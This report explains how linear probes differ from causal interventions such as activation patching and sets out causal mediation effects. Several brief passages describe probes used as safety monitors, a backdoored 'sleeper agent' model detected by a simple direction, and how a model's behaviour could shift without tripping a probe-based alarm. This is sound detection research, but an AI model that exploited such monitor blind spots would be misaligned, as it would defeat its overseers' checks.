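# Probing Accuracy and Causal Use: Does a Network Rely on What Can Be Decoded from Its Activations?

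## What do probes and patches measure?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of calculations, and researchers can record every number it computes along the way. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact about the input from those numbers, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a statement is true. An activation patch overwrites some of the numbers partway through a run and lets the calculation continue, so that a researcher can see what happens to the output. Probes take little compute and are often very accurate, but an accurate probe does not show that the network uses the fact being predicted. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, notes that early work largely assumed that the network did use it.

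### Activations and the residual stream

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer and one position for one input. After the last layer, a matrix converts the activation into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, which determine the model's probabilities for the next token.

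Each block adds its output to the vector that came before it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. At a given position, after layer $\ell$, it is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of the attention block and the MLP in layer $k$. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step before each block.) Every block takes its input from this sum and adds its result back to it, and the layers have no other channel between them.

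Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so a probe on a late activation can pick up information that only an earlier layer used. The sum also has no natural axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, and the weight matrices to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore little reason to expect a concept to correspond to a single coordinate of the vector.

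So researchers look instead for directions, which are lines through the space of activations. A vector $u$ of length one specifies a direction, and the dot product $u \cdot h$ gives the position of an activation $h$ along it. Every coordinate of $h$ may contribute to this number. A subspace extends the idea to several dimensions. It is a hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list counterexamples in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and therefore treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

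### Training and scoring a linear probe

A language model should complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher might ask whether the activation at the last word contains information about the landmark's country. The word "in" doesn't indicate a country, so if the information is there, attention must have moved it from "Colosseum".

The researcher collects sentences about landmarks in Italy and France, labels each one $z = 1$ for Italy or $z = 0$ for France, runs them all through the network, and saves the activation $h$ at one layer and at the last position. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. A linear probe is the function

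$$\hat{p}(z = 1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to reduce a penalty that grows as the probe puts less probability on the correct label. The researcher then scores the probe on sentences it has not seen, usually by its accuracy. The vector $w$, scaled to length one, is the probe's direction: activations far along it one way get the label "Italy", and activations far along it the other way get "France".

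A probe's score means little without a comparison, because a probe can recover a fair amount even from the random features of an untrained network. Belinkov illustrates the problem by asking whether a hypothetical score of 87.8 is high or low. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a widely used control that gives the probe random labels it can only memorise. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Linear probes tend to have high selectivity and more flexible probes low selectivity, which is one reason linear probes are popular. In this report, a concept is decodable when a probe predicts it from activations better than suitable controls allow.

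The probe's training data consists of activations paired with labels and does not include the network's own output. If someone replaced every layer above the probed one with random numbers, the probe would have the same weights and the same accuracy, even though the network could no longer complete the sentence. A probe's accuracy is therefore evidence about the layers below it, and not about whether the layers above use the information it decodes.

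### Patching, ablation and steering

To learn what the later layers use, a researcher has to change an activation and see how the output changes. The Colosseum sentence comes from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a practical guide whose procedure needs a second prompt, "The Louvre is in". In the source run, the researcher runs the model on the Louvre sentence and saves its activations. In the base run, the researcher runs the model on the Colosseum sentence but overwrites the activation at a chosen layer and position with the saved one. Everything after that point recomputes as normal. If the model is now more likely to answer "Paris", the activation at that layer and position carries information that later layers use to tell the two landmarks apart.

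The choice of source prompt determines what the patch tests. The two English sentences have the same grammar and are both about a location, so a patch between them doesn't change the language, grammar or topic. If the source were the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro", the landmark would stay the same but the language would change, so the patch would test where the network represents the language of the prompt.

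Ablation is a cruder method in which the researcher sets the activation to zero, or to its average over many sentences, and checks whether performance drops. Heimersheim and Nanda slightly prefer the average because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Either edit removes everything at that site at once (the landmark, the language, the kind of sentence), so a drop in performance could come from losing any of it. Steering adds a vector to the activation during the run, such as a multiple of a probe's direction $w$, or of the difference between the average activation for Italian landmarks and the average for French ones.

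All three edits also work on a single direction, and this is how they make contact with probes. For a direction $u$ of length one, patching and ablation both replace $h$ by

$$h' = h + (c - u \cdot h)\,u,$$

which moves the activation to position $c$ along $u$ and leaves every perpendicular direction untouched. In a patch, $c$ is the position of the source activation. In an ablation, it is zero or an average. Steering uses $h' = h + \alpha u$, with a strength $\alpha$ that the researcher picks, so the result depends on where the activation started. Some invented numbers may help. Say the Colosseum activation sits at $+3$ along the "Italy" direction and the Louvre activation at $-2$. A patch moves the Colosseum to $-2$, a value that the network itself produced for a real sentence. A zero ablation moves it to $0$. Steering with $\alpha = -4$ moves it to $-1$, and steering with $\alpha = -40$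 moves it to $-37$, where perhaps no sentence has ever put it.

To say how far the output moved, the usual measure is the logit difference, here

$$Y = \text{logit}(\text{Rome}) - \text{logit}(\text{Paris}).$$

The logit difference, the base answer's logit minus the source answer's, should be positive in the base run and negative in the source run, and a patched run typically falls somewhere in between. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends this measure. Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend it, because components add to the residual stream and their additions translate more or less directly into additions to the logit difference. Probabilities are harder to interpret because raising a logit by two can raise the answer's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. A known flaw of the logit difference is that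 a patch that breaks the model will lower the logit of its top answer, which shifts the difference as if the patch had carried information from the source run. Looking at the two logits separately usually distinguishes these cases.

### Setting a node by hand

A causal graph is a diagram in which each node is a variable and each arrow means that one variable helps to determine another. A neural network can be read as such a graph, with the input, each activation, and the output as nodes and the network's computations as arrows. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability research by the kind of internal unit each study treats as a mediator, meaning a variable on a path between a cause and its outcome. They complain that studies often leave that unit undefined.

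The standard notation for an edit is Judea Pearl's $do()$. Writing $do(H = h')$ means: ignore whatever would normally determine the node $H$, set it to $h'$ by hand, and let everything downstream follow. The effect of an edit on an input $x$ is then

$$Y(x) - Y(x;\, do(H = h')).$$

A researcher can run a network on the same sentence twice, with and without an edit to the network's activations, and any difference in the output comes from the edit. Epidemiologists can't make this comparison because they can never observe the same patient both with and without a treatment.

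The notation $do(H = h')$ means setting $H$ to $h'$, as opposed to observing that $H$ equals $h'$. Across a thousand unedited runs, activations far along the "Italy" direction will correlate with answers like "Rome" and "Venice". This would happen even if no later layer took any input from that direction, because the landmark's name determines both the activation and the answer. When we set the activation by hand and leave the name unchanged, the name no longer determines the activation. If the answer then changes, something downstream depends on the activation.

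A probe estimates $P(z \mid H = h)$, an association between a concept and an activation. The claim that the network uses the concept is about $Y$ under $do(H = h')$, where $h'$ differs from $h$ only in the concept. Most of the difficulty lies in meeting that condition, because the graph has a node for the activation but none for "country", which is a label the researcher supplies. The researcher has to decide which change to the vector counts as changing the country, and the probe's direction is only one candidate. The researcher also has to decide what else to hold fixed. The controlled direct effect, a quantity from causal mediation analysis, makes that second choice explicit.

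### Presence, reliance and editability

Papers on probing often run together three claims that need different evidence.

Presence means that the information is there: a probe can decode the concept from the activation. A well-controlled probe is enough to show this.

Reliance means that the network's output ordinarily depends on that information at that place. Showing this requires editing the activations, preferably within the range of values the network produces by itself, as in the patch from $+3$ to $-2$. Information can be present without the network relying on it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took an existing probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, and broke it down into finer features. The probe was accurate, but it combined features the model used with features it mostly did not. Ablating the features that mattered to both the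 probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Ablating an equal number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random features.

Editability means that changing the activation changes behaviour in the intended way. It differs from reliance, and either can occur without the other. Steering at $\alpha = -40$ may well change the answer, but Barez and colleagues warn that a successful steer can work through pathways the network does not normally use for that purpose. An edit may also fail even though the network relies on the information, because the network keeps a second copy elsewhere or because the edit missed part of the first. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) trained probes to flag hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up, and then tried to correct them by steering. The correction failed in all seven models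 tested. This is good evidence against editability by this method, but it does not show whether those models rely on the decoded signal.

The relevant claim depends on the goal. A researcher who wants to explain why a model answered "Rome" needs evidence of reliance, and a developer who wants to steer a model needs evidence of editability. A developer who only wants an alarm often needs only presence. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that screen prompts to Google's Gemini models for attempted cyberattacks. When the score passes a threshold, the system can intervene before the model continues. This use doesn't require the model to act on what the probe detects. Barez and colleagues make the same point with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. Researchers computed a simple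 direction from a few question-and-answer pairs unrelated to the trigger, and it separated triggered from normal runs almost perfectly. The proposed explanation is that the two kinds of run differ so much that many directions would have separated them.

A probe used as an alarm can work by detecting something correlated with the behaviour, but only for as long as the correlation lasts. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did not generalise to long ones. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that, in two small language models, the features behind a probe's score overlapped little with the features that drove the model's text. If the same is true of the large models that developers monitor, a model's behaviour could change without affecting the features behind the probe's score, and the alarm would not go off.

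## Why can a network carry information that it does not use?

In an appendix to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues describe a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three digits $i$, $j$ and $k$ and outputs their sum. Between the input and the output sit three units,

$$u_1 = i + j, \qquad u_2 = i + j + k, \qquad u_3 = k,$$

and the output is $0 \cdot u_1 + 1 \cdot u_2 + 0 \cdot u_3$. A probe can read $i + j$ from $u_1$ and $k$ from $u_3$ without a single error. Someone who saw only these scores might well conclude that the network adds the first two digits and then adds the third, as a person would. Patching shows otherwise. Let the base run be (1, 2, 3) and the source run (4, 5, 6). If the network worked in two steps, replacing the 3 in $u_1$ by the source run's 9 would raise the output from 6 to 12. The output stays at 6, because the weight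 on $u_1$ is zero. Replacing $u_2$ changes it to 15.

Geiger and colleagues set those zeros by hand, so the example proves only that a network can carry decodable information without using it. Trained networks also do this, because they retain information from their input and earlier training, and because they use features that happen to correlate with the concept being probed. Sometimes the probe has learned the task itself.

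### Information inherited from the input

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treated probing as an estimate of mutual information. Let $T$ be a property of the text, such as a word's part of speech, $S$ the sentence, and $R$ the activations that a network computes from it. The mutual information between property and activations is

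$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

where the entropy $H(T)$ measures the uncertainty about the property beforehand, and $H(T \mid R)$ measures what remains once the activations are known. The network computes $R$ from $S$ alone, so a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, applies:

$$I(T;R) \le I(T;S).$$

Processing cannot add information about the input, so even the strongest probe can recover from a layer only what the sentence already contained. That includes facts the sentence never states, such as the Colosseum's location, because mutual information measures what an ideal observer could infer, given knowledge of how sentences and properties are related. That observer can infer the country from the word "Colosseum" before the network has computed anything.

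If every sentence produces different activations, the sentence can in principle be worked out from them, and the inequality becomes an equality. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the activations of BERT, a 2018 transformer that was for years the most common subject of probing papers, contain exactly as much information about syntax as the raw sentence does. They called this conclusion cynical. It implies that we could learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT.

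In 2020, it was a plausible assumption that different prompts produce different activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proved this for decoder-only transformers, which include most current language models but not BERT. For any two different prompts, the distance between their activations at the last token is a very smooth function of the network's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. It is not zero everywhere, because at least one choice of weights separates the two prompts. Random initial weights have zero probability of falling in the zero-volume set, and gradient descent does not push them into it. Billions of comparisons in six language models found no two prompts with the same activations.

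The activation at the end of "The Colosseum is in" differs from that of every other prompt, so some probe could in principle read from it the landmark's country, the number of letters in the prompt, or whether the third word is a verb. Nobody would suggest that the later layers use all of these properties. Every property of the prompt is present in this sense, so a property's presence is not evidence that the network uses it.

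Properties differ in how hard they are to extract. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes the same point about whole prompts, since exactly one text fits a given set of activations but finding it efficiently is hard. Ease of extraction matters for use because a later layer can also do only a limited amount of computation. An attention head or an MLP begins by multiplying the (rescaled) residual stream by a matrix, so it can pick up in one step a concept that lies along a direction. It could hardly pick up one that takes a long search to recover. Linear probes therefore find information that the next layer could easily use, though it may not use it, and this seems a better argument for them than their simplicity.

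Pimentel and colleagues called for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction but did not offer one, and their own experiments showed the need. In eleven languages they compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence. For parts of speech, BERT yielded more information in only five languages, and always by less than 9%. For grammatical relations between words, it yielded more in every language, by at most 12%. In several languages the estimated gain was negative, which the theorem forbids, because the probes had too little training data to approach the ideal observer. Pimentel and Ryan Cotterell revised the theory in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), where the observer has to learn from limited data. Under their new measure the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so a layer can make information more available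 than it was in the text. The 2020 result remains true in the limit of unlimited data.

### Information that the training task did not need

In practice, a network might still discard information that its task doesn't require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. From a standard collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs, they kept only those in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left 69,652 pairs for training. Tense never varies in this set, so it cannot help a network tell the three answers apart. They built two more sets this way, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular direct objects. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples of the ordinary data.

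The networks were typical of the period and small by today's standards. Each turned a sentence into a single vector. The simplest added up the word vectors, and the others were BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that process a sentence in both directions. All started from GloVe word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. Ravichander and colleagues then froze each network and trained a probe on its sentence vectors, using sentences in which the property did vary. The words that carried the property in the probe's test sentences did not occur in its training sentences, so the probe could not succeed by memorising words.

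These are the probing accuracies (in percent) for the BiLSTM that averages its states over the sentence. Chance is 50.

| Starting word vectors | Property during training | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | varied | 82.9 | 79.5 | 76.1 |
| GloVe | constant | 82.8 | 78.8 | 75.5 |
| Random | varied | 63.8 | 68.5 | 63.9 |
| Random | constant | 63.1 | 69.1 | 63.8 |

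Holding the property constant barely changed accuracy. Across all four GloVe-based networks and all three properties, the largest drop was 2.6 points, and accuracy rose in two cases.

Most of the information about tense came from the word vectors. When the researchers trained the averaging BiLSTM on the full dataset, replacing GloVe with random starting vectors cut the probing accuracy for tense from 82.5% to 61.4%, a loss of about two thirds of its margin over chance. For subject and object number, the loss was closer to one third. GloVe places words with similar uses close together, so a verb's vector already contains much information about its tense, and training on inference evidently didn't remove it. Probing the finished network therefore measures the effects of both GloVe's training and the inference training, even if a study credits the result to the inference task. But the word vectors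 don't explain everything, since the probe stayed above chance with random starting vectors and a constant property.

To see how little reason a network needs, Ravichander and colleagues invented a task with strings of the letters *a* and *b*. One string "entails" another if both begin with the same letter. They then inserted a *c* somewhere after the first letter, following one of four rules:

- into a random half of the strings, as pure noise;
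- into premises that begin with *a*, which is unrelated to the answer;
- into all strings that begin with *a*, which partly explains the answer;
- into both strings whenever the answer is "entailed", which gives the answer away.

In all four cases, including pure noise, a probe could tell whether a string contained a *c* with accuracy well above chance. When the researchers varied the size of the network's state from 10 to 600 units, the network's task accuracy barely changed, but the probe did worse on the smaller networks. Larger probes did not reliably do better. A network with spare capacity seems not to filter out irrelevant details. Activations in current language models have thousands of dimensions, so one would expect them to contain more of these details, although the experiment tested only up to 600 units.

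These experiments show that the training task gave the network no reason to encode tense, but they don't show that tense has no effect on the trained network's answers. If a network has seen only the past tense, training did not teach it to ignore the present tense, so a present-tense sentence might shift its answers by accident. Testing this would require changing or erasing the tense in the sentence vector and rerunning the rest of the network, as later erasure studies do.

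The conclusion that high probing accuracy is not evidence that a network uses the decoded information has held up well. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats the distinction between available information and causal use as well established. The pattern also appears in transformers. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) decodes the correct answer from the final layer with 73.9% accuracy on trials where the model answered incorrectly.

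### Correlation with something the network uses

A probe will use any feature of the activations that predicts its label. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe that predicts a word's part of speech with 85% accuracy. Many words almost always belong to one part of speech, so the probe may be identifying the word and predicting its category from that. A language model certainly uses the identity of words, but the probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model also uses a separate representation of "noun".

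Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, measured how far such correlations can inflate a score. They wrote an algorithm that changes only the grammatical gender of a noun in a Spanish sentence and of the articles and adjectives that must agree with it. It turns "La mujer dio a luz a 6 bebés" (the woman gave birth to six babies) into the same sentence about a man, which is grammatical but unlikely. The topic of a sentence helps to predict the gender of its nouns in ordinary text, but not in a dataset that includes the altered sentences. Probes that predicted gender from whole-sentence representations scored above 90% on ordinary text but only around 60%, close to chance, on that dataset.

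So a probe for gender can be accurate, and the network can rely on the same features as the probe, even if the network does not use *gender* itself. When several features are correlated in ordinary text, we can't tell from the probe's accuracy on that text which of them it relies on.

Researchers can control for the correlates they think of. Conditional probing, an approach from 2021, gives the probe a control variable, such as the word's identity, alongside the activation. Shen and colleagues work in the opposite direction, using a regression to predict the activations from several sets of features. They then drop one set at a time and measure how much more of the variation goes unexplained. If dropping the grammatical features makes the prediction worse while the word vectors are still in the regression, the activations vary with grammar beyond what those vectors capture. Shen and colleagues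 found this in their text and speech models, so word identity does not fully explain the link between activations and grammar there. They state that the method is observational and cannot establish what role a feature plays in the model's computation.

### When the probe has learned the task

A probe may be accurate because of its own training. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predicted which of 45 part-of-speech tags a word had from the activations of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. For their random-label control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition throughout.

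An MLP probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was only 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26.0. The MLP's 0.1-point advantage on the real tags is poor evidence of anything in ELMo, because the probe could memorise so much. The linear probe also memorised a lot, as its 71.2% on random tags shows. Dropout, the usual way of restraining a probe, did not improve the MLP's selectivity, but shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised it to 16.6 and barely changed accuracy on the real tags.

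Selectivity also cast doubt on comparisons between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), and earlier papers had taken differences like this to mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer and that the probe relied on it.

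Pimentel and colleagues objected to the control because it penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. They also argued that, in information-theoretic terms, learning a task is the same as finding information about it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different kind of probe, which scored 74.5% on the random tags and so looked unselective, although the paper's other experiments had pointed the opposite way. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that the representation carries no information about random labels. That explanation has some merit, since the activation contains the word's identity, which determines its random tag.

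Despite these objections, Barez and colleagues still present the control as the baseline for probes in late 2026, and researchers now adapt it to the specific shortcuts they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 probes still beat their shuffled controls.

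Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, wanted to be surer that a probe's score reflects the language model and not the probe. They trained a language model on programs that steer a robot around a grid. The training text showed the grid only at the start and end of each program. For the intermediate steps, their probes had to predict the robot's position, its direction, and whether it faced a rock.

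The rules of the grid world affect a probe's score by three routes: they shape the text that trains the language model, they determine the labels that train the probe, and they determine the labels that score it. The researchers cared about the route through the language model. Let $\text{acc}(A, B)$ be the probe's accuracy when the language model has trained on world $A$ and the probe's labels come from world $B$. With $M$ as the true world and $M'$ as one with different rules, the quantity they wanted is

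$$\text{acc}(M, M) - \text{acc}(M', M),$$

the accuracy lost if the language model had grown up in the wrong world. Measuring this directly means training a second language model. Jin and Rinard instead keep the model and change the probe's labels, which gives $\text{acc}(M, M) - \text{acc}(M, M')$. They prove that this difference never exceeds the one they want, provided that $M'$ is a "valid baseline", which roughly means that its labels are no harder to predict. Their $M'$ is the same grid with the meanings of three commands permuted, so that "turn right" makes the robot turn left, for example. A probe that worked out the robot's path by itself should manage equally well under either set of rules.

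The difference was positive for linear probes and for both sizes of MLP, and it changed the ranking of the results. Some intermediate states came at steps where training programs had also ended, so the training text had shown grids from that stage, while others came at steps where no training program ended. With the two MLPs, raw accuracy was lower for the first group (about 48% and 51%, against 52% and 58%), but the part that Jin and Rinard could attribute to the language model was larger (about 12 and 15 points, against 4 and 7).

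The method needs a plausible alternative world, and for many concepts there isn't one. For example, Jin and Rinard ask what text would look like if "dog" were an adverb. The choice of world also matters. When they swapped only left and right turns, the labels hardly changed and the difference was indistinguishable from noise. A positive result is strong evidence that the language model learned to represent the robot's state, but not that it uses that representation when it writes a program, because the calculation, like any probe's score, leaves out the model's output.

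### Causes that a probe overlooks

Brain researchers met the same problem earlier because they also train classifiers on recorded activity. In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) used causal graphs to work out what such a classifier can reveal. Their counterexamples show that a classifier can rely on activity that has no causal link to the stimulus or response it decodes, and can ignore activity that does.

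Suppose a classifier predicts a hand movement $R$ from brain signals recorded just before it, and the true graph is

$$X_1 \leftarrow H \rightarrow R,$$

where $H$ is some activity that nobody recorded. The signal $X_1$ helps to predict the movement, but changing $X_1$ would do nothing to it. In a language model the prompt can play the part of $H$, as the landmark's name did for the "Italy" direction and the answer.

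Now suppose that the graph is

$$X_2 \rightarrow X_1 \rightarrow R.$$

Here $X_2$ causes the movement by acting through $X_1$. A classifier that already has $X_1$ gains nothing from $X_2$, so it can ignore $X_2$. A researcher who treated the classifier's chosen signals as a list of causes would leave out $X_2$, even though disturbing it would change the movement. The same mistake could occur with a probe trained on two layers at once, if the later layer repeats information from the earlier one.

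A probe can also give a large weight to a feature that is unrelated to the concept. Let $X_1$ be a stimulus plus noise, and let $X_2$ be the noise alone. Subtracting $X_2$ from $X_1$ recovers the stimulus exactly, so a linear classifier gives the two features weights of equal size and opposite sign, though $X_2$ by itself carries no information about the stimulus. A probe's direction can include such units and, depending on how the probe is fitted, can also put weight on directions along which the activations barely vary. Moving an activation along the probe's direction then changes more than the concept.

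Ravichander and colleagues remark that a probe's failure can be more informative than its success, because if even a strong probe cannot decode a property at some site, the network is unlikely to be using it there. Weichwald and colleagues derive a related rule that a signal does not cause a response if the two are statistically independent. The rule assumes that causal paths never cancel exactly. For example, if a feature raises the logit of "Rome" by one path and lowers it equally by another, the feature and the answer look unrelated while both paths are active. To detect the feature's effects, an experimenter has to change the feature while holding one of the paths fixed.

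## What is a controlled direct effect?

Suppose a contraceptive pill can cause blood clots (thrombosis). The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself makes thrombosis more likely, so the pill raises the risk by one path and lowers it by another. *Direct and Indirect Effects – An Information Theoretic Perspective* (Schamberg, Xie and colleagues, 2020) considers the extreme case in which the two paths cancel exactly. The pill then has no overall effect on the rate of thrombosis, but it still raises the risk for women who would not have become pregnant without it.

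The example comes from a 1976 paper by Hesslow. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, used it to explain why a researcher might measure the direct path by itself. The overall effect depends on how many of the women would otherwise have become pregnant, which depends partly on marital status. The direct path is biological and should be much the same in any population. To measure it, a researcher has to change who takes the pill without letting the pill change who becomes pregnant.

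### Holding the mediator fixed

Let $X$ be the cause (the pill), $M$ the mediator (pregnancy) and $Y$ the outcome (thrombosis). Write $Y_x$ for the outcome under $do(X = x)$, and $Y_{xm}$ for the outcome when someone sets both $X$ to $x$ and $M$ to $m$. The total effect of changing the cause from a baseline value $x^*$ to a new value $x$ is

$$\text{TE} = Y_x - Y_{x^*},$$

where the mediator responds to the change as it normally would. The controlled direct effect is the same difference with the mediator fixed at $m$ both times:

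$$\text{CDE}(m) = Y_{xm} - Y_{x^*m}.$$

Each formula applies to one individual, and a study usually reports the average over many.

Each value of $m$ has its own CDE, and these can differ. For example, the pill might cause clots in women who are not pregnant but add no risk in women who are. Pearl therefore counts $X$ as having a controlled direct effect if the difference is nonzero for at least one $m$, so a single CDE of zero does not rule out a direct effect. Whether an effect is direct also depends on which mediators the researcher holds fixed. The pill presumably acts on clotting through a long chain of chemical steps, and we call that path direct only because the graph has no nodes for those steps.

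James Robins, a doctor who moved into statistics, introduced the controlled direct effect in 1986, though not under that name. According to Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, his interest in causation began when he testified in workers' compensation cases, where lawyers asked him whether chemicals at work had probably caused a death or illness. He found that mainstream biostatistics excluded this question from formal discussion. Social scientists had already measured direct effects, but with linear models, in which the direct effect is the same whatever value the mediator is held at.

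### Natural effects

The choice of $m$ matters when the cause's effect depends on the mediator. In Pearl's example, a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may strengthen or weaken the drug's effect. One patient takes aspirin if and only if given the drug, and the drug works for this patient only with aspirin. If a doctor always withholds aspirin, the drug has no effect, and the CDE is zero. If the doctor always gives aspirin, the patient recovers with the drug and stays ill without it, so the CDE is not zero.

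The natural direct effect removes the choice by holding the mediator at the value it takes for that individual at baseline. With $M_{x^*}$ for this value,

$$\text{NDE} = Y_{x,\,M_{x^*}} - Y_{x^*}.$$

Untreated, the patient takes no aspirin. The NDE is therefore zero, even though the CDE at an ordinary dose is not.

Doctors deciding whether to encourage aspirin during treatment need to know the CDE at different aspirin doses. A manufacturer who wants to sell a version of the drug that causes no headaches needs the NDE, because patients would still take whatever aspirin they take for other reasons. The new version would be useless for the patient above.

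For an indirect effect, we move only the mediator, from $M_{x^*}$ to $M_x$, and leave the cause where it is. The cause can stay at its baseline value or at its new value, which gives two quantities, the pure indirect effect and the total indirect effect:

$$\text{PIE} = Y_{x^*,\,M_x} - Y_{x^*}, \qquad \text{TIE} = Y_x - Y_{x,\,M_{x^*}}.$$

The PIE is the effect that appears when only the mediator changes, and the TIE is the part of the effect that is lost when the mediator stays fixed. If aspirin alone has no effect on the disease, the patient who takes it only when given the drug has a PIE of zero and a TIE equal to the drug's full effect.

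*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a similar example from a book by Pearl and Mackenzie, about a drug that activates certain proteins and then works with them to attack the disease. Neither the drug nor the active proteins work alone. An experimenter who changed only the drug, and then only the proteins, would find no effect either time and might conclude that the treatment doesn't work.

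The names of these quantities vary between papers. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, called the NDE the "pure direct effect" and also defined the TIE. Pearl kept their direct effect but renamed it "natural", and his "natural indirect effect" is the PIE. Other papers use the same phrase for the TIE. *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke*, for instance, defines the natural indirect effect as the PIE plus an interaction term, which equals the TIE. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* distinguishes the two as the "pure" and "total" natural indirect effects. When the phrase appears without either adjective, the reader has to check the formula to see whether the cause is held at its old value or its new one.

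### A numerical example

Let

$$Y = X + M + 2XM, \qquad M = X,$$

and let $X$ go from 0 to 1. The last term of the first equation contributes only when neither variable is zero. The four combinations of values give $Y_{00} = 0$, $Y_{10} = 1$, $Y_{01} = 1$ and $Y_{11} = 4$, where the first subscript is the value of $X$ and the second the value of $M$. Left alone, $M$ is 0 before the change and 1 after it.

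| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | $Y_{11} - Y_{00}$ | 4 |
| CDE, holding $M$ at 0 | $Y_{10} - Y_{00}$ | 1 |
| CDE, holding $M$ at 1 | $Y_{11} - Y_{01}$ | 3 |
| NDE | $Y_{10} - Y_{00}$ | 1 |
| PIE | $Y_{01} - Y_{00}$ | 1 |
| TIE | $Y_{11} - Y_{10}$ | 3 |
| Interaction | TIE − PIE | 2 |

The NDE and the PIE add up to 2, only half of the total effect. The missing 2 is the interaction, which appears only when $X$ and $M$ change together. We can still split the total effect into a direct and an indirect part in two ways, and Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues (2020) write out both in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis*. The first adds the NDE of 1 to the TIE of 3, which counts the interaction as indirect. The second adds the PIE of 1 to the direct effect we get by holding $M$ at its new value, which is 3, and this counts the interaction as direct. One could therefore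 defend either 75% or 25% as the share of the effect that passes through $M$.

The interaction is also the difference between the two CDEs, 3 − 1 = 2. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes it as the change in the cause's effect when the mediator goes from its baseline value to its new one. If we delete the term $2XM$, the interaction is zero, every direct effect and every indirect effect is 1, and the total effect is 2, which is why so many definitions were unnecessary for the older linear models.

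The measured effect also depends on the direction of the experiment. Suppose we start from $X = 1$, where $Y$ is 4, and move only the mediator back to 0. The outcome falls to 1, a change of −3. Pearl proved that, in general, the TIE of a change is the PIE of the reverse change with its sign flipped. Two experimenters who study the same mediator from opposite starting points can therefore correctly measure effects of size 1 and 3. Experiments are needed to determine whether transformers contain interactions like this.

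### Why there is no controlled indirect effect

Holding $M$ fixed blocks the path through $M$, so any effect that remains is direct. We can't isolate the path through $M$ in the same way, because the direct path has no variable on it to hold fixed. Holding $X$ fixed would block the direct path, but it would also stop $X$ from changing $M$.

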